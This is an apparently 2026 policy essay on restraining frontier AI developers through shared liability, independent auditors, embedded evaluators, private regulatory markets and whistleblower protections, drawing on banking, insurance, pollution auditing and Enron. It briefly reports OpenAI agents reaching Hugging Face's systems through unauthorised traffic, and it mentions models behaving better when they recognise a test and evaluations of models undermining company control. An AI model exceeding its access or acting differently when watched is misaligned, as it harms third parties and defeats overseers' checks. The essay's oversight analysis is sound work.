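In 1853 New York's banks founded a clearing house to settle payments among themselves. During a panic it issued certificates that members short of cash could use to pay each other. If a bank that had borrowed certificates failed and its collateral didn't cover the debt, the other members shared the loss. Members therefore had a reason to inspect one another's books, and they could press a bank to change by threatening to expel it, since an expelled bank would struggle to do business. In October 1907, after the president of the Mercantile National Bank was caught up in a failed speculation in copper shares, the clearing house examined the bank and made him resign before supporting the bank.

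But the trust companies, which competed with the banks for deposits, had mostly stayed out of the clearing house because they did not want to hold as much cash as it demanded. A few days later, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest. The clearing house did not rescue it, and its collapse spread the panic across the city. The banks had kept each other in order fairly well, but they had no power over the trust companies, where the danger arose.

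American insurance companies have the opposite problem. They pay for one another's failures but hardly watch one another. When an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims and charges the surviving insurers for much of the cost. Each pays in proportion to its sales, regardless of how risky it is, up to a yearly limit of 2% of its premiums in most states. Many can pass some of the cost on to customers or deduct it from their taxes. State officials supervise the insurers, and the fund steps in only after one has failed.

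Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, explain how an insurer can exploit this. A nearly bankrupt company can raise cash by selling a lot of new policies, because customers pay now and claim later. Customers would normally avoid such a company, but they have little to fear if the fund will pay their claims. More than a third of the failed insurers in their study had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they collapsed. The study covered only failed companies, so it cannot prove that the funds caused the growth. Mayers, Lee and Smith, in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that insurers' investments became riskier after states set up the funds, though the increase was significant only among shareholder-owned insurers.

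### Shared liability for AI developers

The guaranty funds are the model for the main proposal to make AI developers liable for one another. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would owe more, under a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

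Friedman hopes that developers would then share their safety research. At present, a company that invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model has trouble profiting from it because competitors can copy it. If the company also had to pay for its competitors' disasters, it would want them to use the method. Developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that gives more cover to members who take more precautions, as large American law firms have done. Friedman leaves the choice to developers, arguing that they know more than regulators and can act faster.

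A developer might take more risks if it expected its competitors to pay. To prevent this, Friedman would normally make the culprit use up everything it has before the others owe anything, so that it loses as much as it would have without the scheme. This is a good answer for the culprit, but the guaranty funds also wait until a company is insolvent, and they still seem to encourage risk because they protect customers who might otherwise have been careful. That matters less when the victims of an AI disaster are strangers who could not have protected themselves. The scheme could avoid most of the problem by paying outsiders first and leaving the developer's business customers to look after their own interests.

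Friedman also considers having the others pay before the culprit is bankrupt if its collapse would end valuable safety work or let a foreign competitor buy its technology. Their payment could be a loan to the culprit. Such an exception would be risky, since every developer would say that the world needs it to stay in business.

The proposed formula is also weak because it uses computing power and revenue, which mainly measure a company's size. A careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. To reward care, the formula would need to use inspectors' findings, much as the nuclear mutual uses INPO's grades.

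A larger gap is that the proposal gives developers a reason to restrain one another but no means of doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. A developer that learned of a competitor's reckless test could perhaps only complain. Business partners are better placed because they have contracts, and a worried customer or supplier can refuse to deal. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would allow joint liability along this supply chain. For rivals, the law would have to create a means of restraint, for example by making membership of a mutual like Trout's a condition of operating.

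### Antitrust, concealment and very large losses

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to hold back a dangerous model might look like collusion to limit supply. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that developers want to work together to prevent catastrophes but fear their agreements would be seen this way. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in court, where judges weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition, and suggests a legal exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption for inspections and shared safety findings seems reasonable. One that let developers agree on release dates would also let them delay a newcomer's product, so a public authority should have to approve such agreements.

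Shared liability can also encourage companies to keep quiet. Before a disaster, the four companies in the example want to find the fifth one's faults. Afterward, each of them owes 25 if a court finds the fifth company liable and nothing otherwise, so an engineer with evidence against that company would work for an employer that prefers to keep it out of court. All five companies would also share an interest in lobbying for weaker liability laws. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme loses its force if courts rarely hold developers liable.

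The history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows how hard it is to get frank inspections from an industry body. INPO at first sent its reports to every operator, and inspectors toned them down because chief executives were nervous about what they might reveal. The reports became franker when INPO began sending them only to the plant's owner, but the public cannot see them. As a partial safeguard, INPO tells the federal regulator about serious problems at particular plants. An AI scheme would need at least a similar reporting rule, and could also reduce what a developer owes after a disaster if it had warned the authorities beforehand.

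Safety standards can become weak when the body that sets them also lobbies for the industry, as the American Petroleum Institute does for oil companies. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any company could meet.

Differences in company size can solve the free-riding problem. If one of the four companies had to pay 70 of the 100, the third inspector would be worth 0.7 to it, more than the cost of 0.6, so it would hire all three by itself. But the industry's largest company would then be inspecting its smaller competitors and learning their secrets. A small company might also be unable to pay its share. If it owes 25 and has only 5 left, somebody else will have to pay the other 20.

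Like the trust companies, foreign developers could remain outside the scheme. An American court would struggle to collect damages from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI for an accident in California. The law could require them to join before selling in the United States, but anyone can download a model that its developer has published for free. American companies would pay for inspections and insurance that their foreign competitors avoid. They would also have no influence over a foreign laboratory whose accident could hurt Americans just as badly.

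Finally, some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay, leaving it judgment-proof. A bill as large as America's for Covid-19, split equally among four surviving developers, would come to $4 trillion each. Even the threat of bankruptcy would not be fully credible, because a government that relied on these companies would be tempted to rescue them.

A fixed limit that every developer could survive would be easier to enforce, but the public would bear the worst losses. Price-Anderson has the same weakness. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Even if the law counted a similar American disaster as three separate accidents, operators would owe no more than $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid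 the rest.

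## Auditors and outside evaluators

Lawmakers, insurers and rivals have to know what a developer is doing before they can restrain it, and the developer decides how much they learn. An auditor examines a company's private records and tells outsiders whether the company's claims are true. Auditors usually have no power to punish anyone, so their reports restrain a company only if someone who reads them can act.

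An auditor can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose it expects to earn 10 from a client over the next few years. If it gives the client a bad report, there is a 60% chance that the client will hire someone more agreeable, which costs the auditor 6 on average. If it gives a false good report, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it 50 in lawsuits and lost business, or 2.5 on average. It does better by lying. An auditor that cares only about money tells the truth if

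*pF* > *dV*,

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *F* is what exposure costs the auditor, *d* is the chance that an honest bad report gets it dismissed, and *V* is the value of the work it would then lose.

If someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor, *d* falls to zero, and even a small risk of exposure keeps the auditor honest. If the client still pays, but someone re-checks the auditor's work often enough to raise *p* to 20%, lying costs the auditor 10 on average, so it tells the truth. But an auditor needs more than independence to be diligent, because it earns the same fee for a lazy report as for a thorough one.

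### The Gujarat experiment

Economists tried both remedies at once in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover proper measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed the rules:

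- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the sites and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to be legal but high enough to be plausible. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from recruiting more honest people.

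The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it mainly used those powers against extreme offenders, so the heaviest polluters faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of official inspections at some Gujarati plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They suspect that the random visits caught fewer extreme offenders than the visits officials chose themselves. If they are right, more inspections are not enough unless they reach the worst offenders.

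The auditing trial tested its main changes together, so it did not measure their separate effects. The changes would also be harder to apply to AI. Smoke can be measured against a legal limit, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions. Random assignment requires a good supply of auditors, and only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The most important difference is that the Gujarati auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down.

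### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

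The partner who ran Andersen's Enron account had built his career on it. He had a great deal to lose if Enron left, while the harm from a scandal would fall mostly on tens of thousands of colleagues. The firm as a whole should have had little reason to give in to Enron, whose fees were less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the American judge Frank Easterbrook had reasoned that an accounting firm would be irrational to hide a client's fraud, since the fees could not make up for the damage to its reputation. He was right about the damage. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm had collapsed long before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

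Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires and dismisses a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell the client most kinds of consulting, and a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects auditors' work, but the client still pays for the audit. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries let the board inspect them and others refused. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Inspection therefore seems to help even when the client pays the auditor.

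Bond ratings give a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays the evaluator. Rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, sold their ratings to investors until Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that were expected to bring high fees or came from weaker borrowers.

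The consequences became serious when the agencies rated securities built from American mortgages. Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of them in 2006, and the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of those. The fact that issuers paid for the ratings cannot explain all of the downgrades, because the fall in house prices also surprised many people who didn't sell ratings.

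### What an evaluator needs to see

Until recently, outside evaluators of AI mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such tests miss. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and how it responds to warnings, which a test of the model does not reveal. And a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. (Apollo sells no cars, so to speak, but it does hope to do this work itself.)

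A test of the finished model would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access to the systems.

An outside auditor would probably take longer. If it visits every three months, an average of six weeks will pass between a fault appearing at a random time and the next visit. If the auditor then needs two months to understand the fault, the total is three and a half months, and a developer that produces a new model every four months will have almost finished the successor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two figures for every generation of model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to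 complete a review defined in advance. Neither figure measures safety, and a developer could manipulate both, but a widening gap would show that review was falling behind development.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors mostly use black-box access, which means sending a model questions and studying its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal workings.

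| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can establish | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff interviews | Whether the company ran its own tests as described; mistakes, but probably not deliberate deception | Early to mid-2026 |
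| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Major decisions as they happen; subtler errors and some deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several separate audit teams | That the company is not hiding anything important | Perhaps late 2027 |

They want all frontier developers to start at level 1, and the most advanced to reach level 2 soon. The auditor should examine the whole company, because protecting the public product doesn't stop a thief from copying the model from a poorly guarded internal server. Findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, since a new tool or a weaker filter can make last month's conclusion wrong.

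Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry out these audits, so they have an interest in deeper and longer ones. The case for access is still persuasive. Enron's deception would have been hard to catch with an audit equivalent to level 1 or 2, where the auditor relies on the company to be broadly truthful. But an auditor also needs a reason to report what it sees. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had excellent access and still approved the company's accounts.

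Brundage and colleagues accept this. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body like the one that inspects American accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on clients.

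The main designs for AI auditing divide these powers differently:

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Embedded evaluator, as developers now use them | Developer | No settled system | Developer |
| Embedded supervisor, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose | Someone independent of the developer | A pool funded by all developers | Supervisor, for a short list of actions |
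| Licensed private overseer | Developer, from a government-approved list | Developer | Depends on the law |

### Auditors hired by the developer

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. It asks companies for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

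1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

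The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

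Awkwardly, the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The companies also set those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a standard that requires very little.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding. The developer can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and nobody re-checks a favourable report, so in the model *d* may be high and *p* low. The board committee provides some protection, but Sarbanes-Oxley goes further. It legally requires a committee to choose the auditor, and government-backed inspectors examine the auditor's work.

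The accord is still worth having. It commits six companies, including some that had promised less before, to the same kind of audit, and a company that dismissed its auditor after signing would have to explain why. It also says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Doing so would be easier once auditors have some experience.

### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed more intrusive oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Under his plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators, who work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree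 on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. The later steps depend on this one because nobody can enforce a limit without a way to check whether it is being followed.

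Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open. Nvidia's Jensen Huang preferred to focus on good engineering and have independent evaluators ask questions, as financial auditors do.

In October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began working on site at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits that description fairly well, since it has traditionally relied on donations and avoided payment from developers for evaluations.

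The first result showed how much control Anthropic had kept over what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The reason is respectable, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe their effect on its findings. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR, which makes its independence from Anthropic more important.

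Accenture, a consulting company, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work independently. If Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Enron's fees were just as small a part of Andersen's. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that slowed adoption could hurt its other work. (By coincidence, Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, though it broke away before Enron collapsed.)

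OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training.

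These are serious projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" he had offered. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of evaluators. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

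Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also lets the company withhold evidence that only an insider could supply. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers can then question the refusal.

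Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but for a finding about reckless management it mainly gives the company time to prepare its defence.

Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but an evaluator whose owners might receive billions from the company it evaluates has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that company.

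### Pay, sanctions and the power to stop

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out what makes those officials effective. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally to action such as blocking a dividend or withdrawing a licence, and the bank knows at each step what comes next. An embedded evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish has neither the secure pay nor these powers.

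Their remedy begins with money. All participating developers would pay into a fund run by an independent body, which would pay the evaluators. This is close to the central pool in Gujarat. (American national banks pay for their own supervision as well, through compulsory fees, so what counts is whether the company can refuse to pay.)

An evaluator with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage. If that failed, someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A contract could create these powers without a new law.

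Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if developers adopted its ideas. The four acknowledge that a developer facing a stop that could set it back years might leave the contract. They suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud suppliers should refuse to deal with a developer that has no supervisor, but the cloud suppliers have stakes in Anthropic, so it is doubtful that they would refuse. Because no developer wants to slow down alone, the four propose that the power to order a stop take effect only after enough developers have signed.

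Supervisors may not use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor who halts an AI model will face furious executives and perhaps a lawsuit, but will usually hear nothing more after letting one through. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop. Because nobody can be sure that an untested power exists, they also propose that each developer test its stopping procedure in front of observers.

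They write that, as far as they can see, no developer has described who outside the company could stop anything. That is true of the evaluators' contracts, but it overlooks Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes letting the government block dangerous models and impose penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Under that plan, evaluators would publish their findings and officials would decide whether to act. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also called for legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators. For now, Anthropic can still overrule its evaluators, but a law of this kind would put AI evaluators in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat, with a regulator ready to act on what they report.

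### Overseers competing for clients

Governments could also create a market for oversight. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from the problem that officials often lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies left to regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They would have the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would watch the results and withdraw licences from those that failed. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.)

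Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives developers a strong reason to join, and gives the private body power over them because it can take the protection away. But it also removes a reason for victims, courts and insurers to watch the developers. If the private body does its job badly, the public will have given up some of its other safeguards for very little.

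Both plans have to prevent overseers from attracting clients by being lenient. Suppose two overseers charge the same fee, but delays cost a developer 20 under the strict one and 5 under the lenient one. The developer will choose the lenient one unless it expects to lose at least 15 by doing so, for instance because the government might withdraw that overseer's licence.

The evidence from other industries is discouraging. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when Fitch, a third large rating agency, won more of the bond market, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more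 likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

Even public regulators can compete in this way. American banks could choose between several federal supervisors, some of which depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier to deal with. Countrywide was close to failure within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

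Hadfield and Clark's answer is to have the government judge overseers by their results. That could work for frequent accidents, such as collisions between self-driving cars, because a lenient overseer's clients would soon have a visibly worse record. It would work badly for rare catastrophes. If an overseer has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, they will cause one every twenty years on average. If lax oversight doubles that chance, they will cause one every ten years. A government counting disasters could not tell the lax overseer from the stricter one until long after the models they oversaw were obsolete.

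The government would have to judge the overseers' methods instead, for example by sending its own experts to repeat a sample of their tests. This requires some of the expertise that the government turned to private overseers for, but checking a sample takes fewer people than supervising every developer. The government could also assign overseers to developers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Overseers would then compete for a licence by showing the government that they were good at finding problems, and could not win clients by promising to overlook them. Developers could no longer choose the cheapest or most convenient overseer, and with only a few qualified organisations, the same overseer would sometimes be assigned to the same developer again.

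## Employees and whistleblowers

A developer's employees can see problems that it does not show to outside evaluators. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress that recounts this exchange, citing The New York Times.

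An employee whose managers ignore a warning can go to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, but may lose their career by doing so. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in pay and shares if her employer dismissed her for reporting a violation, and she thinks there is a 60% chance of that. Reporting then has an expected cost of $600,000 and earns her nothing. A law against retaliation lets her sue for her job and lost pay, though she may wait years for a judgment. If she can report in confidence, the chance of dismissal might drop to 10%, and the expected cost to $100,000. A reward of 20% of a $5 million penalty would pay her $1 million, or $300,000 on average if she has a 30% chance of receiving it. With that reward, she could expect to gain $200,000 by reporting in confidence, but would still expect to lose $300,000 by reporting openly.

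### Suing on the government's behalf

The best-known American reward scheme dates from the Civil War, when contractors were cheating the Union army. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower generally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone and receive 25% to 30%. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

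The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act in the year to September 2025, the most ever. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, also a record. (Defendants were still appealing some of the largest judgments.)

Whistleblowers can sue without waiting for an official to act, so an agency that is lazy or friendly to the accused cannot stop a case just by ignoring it, although the government can ask the court to dismiss it. Whistleblowers may lose this power. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that it was unconstitutional because it let them exercise government power without a proper appointment, and the case went to appeal.

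The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, one of whom received $279 million. SEC rules also forbid companies to obstruct reports, for example with confidentiality agreements. But whistleblowers cannot pursue the case themselves if the SEC does nothing.

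### Do rewards expose more fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, more than the media and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

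To see whether rewards lead employees to report fraud, the three economists looked at health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health companies also employ many doctors and nurses with professional duties to patients. The study could count only frauds that somebody exposed, and the same economists later estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that about two-thirds stay hidden.

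Whistleblower rewards may do more good by deterring fraud than by recovering money. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Suits that brought in $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion over the following five years, because other providers also stopped the practices at issue.

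Critics worry that rewards encourage false accusations. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might accuse her boss of fraud and hope for a settlement. The whistleblower gets nothing unless the government recovers money, so a false claim rarely pays, but the company still has to defend itself. The Justice Department takes over only about a quarter of False Claims Act suits, and the rest bring in a small share of the money recovered. Many of those remaining suits are weak, though not necessarily dishonest. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) reviewed the American schemes in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* and found little evidence that they produce large numbers of malicious claims.

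Another objection is that employees will save up evidence for a reward instead of telling a manager who could fix the problem. Britain's financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014 partly for this reason. A drop in internal reports would be a real loss. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined about two million internal reports and found that companies whose staff reported more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines afterwards.

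So far, rewards do not seem to have stopped employees from reporting problems internally first. The SEC has said that roughly four in five of the insiders it rewarded had first raised the matter at work, though this may overstate how common internal reporting is, because it counts only people who received awards. The scheme's rules also encourage internal reporting. Someone who reports internally and goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the earlier date, and so does not lose the reward to a faster colleague. The law on retaliation, however, gives employees a reason to go to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the scheme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her boss has to rely on other, often weaker laws.

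### OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws that followed

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

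The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it deals with illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

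California addressed part of that complaint with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. A developer may not punish or silence an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

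The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It also protects them only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect an employee who tells a reporter or an outside researcher, and it offers no reward for reporting.

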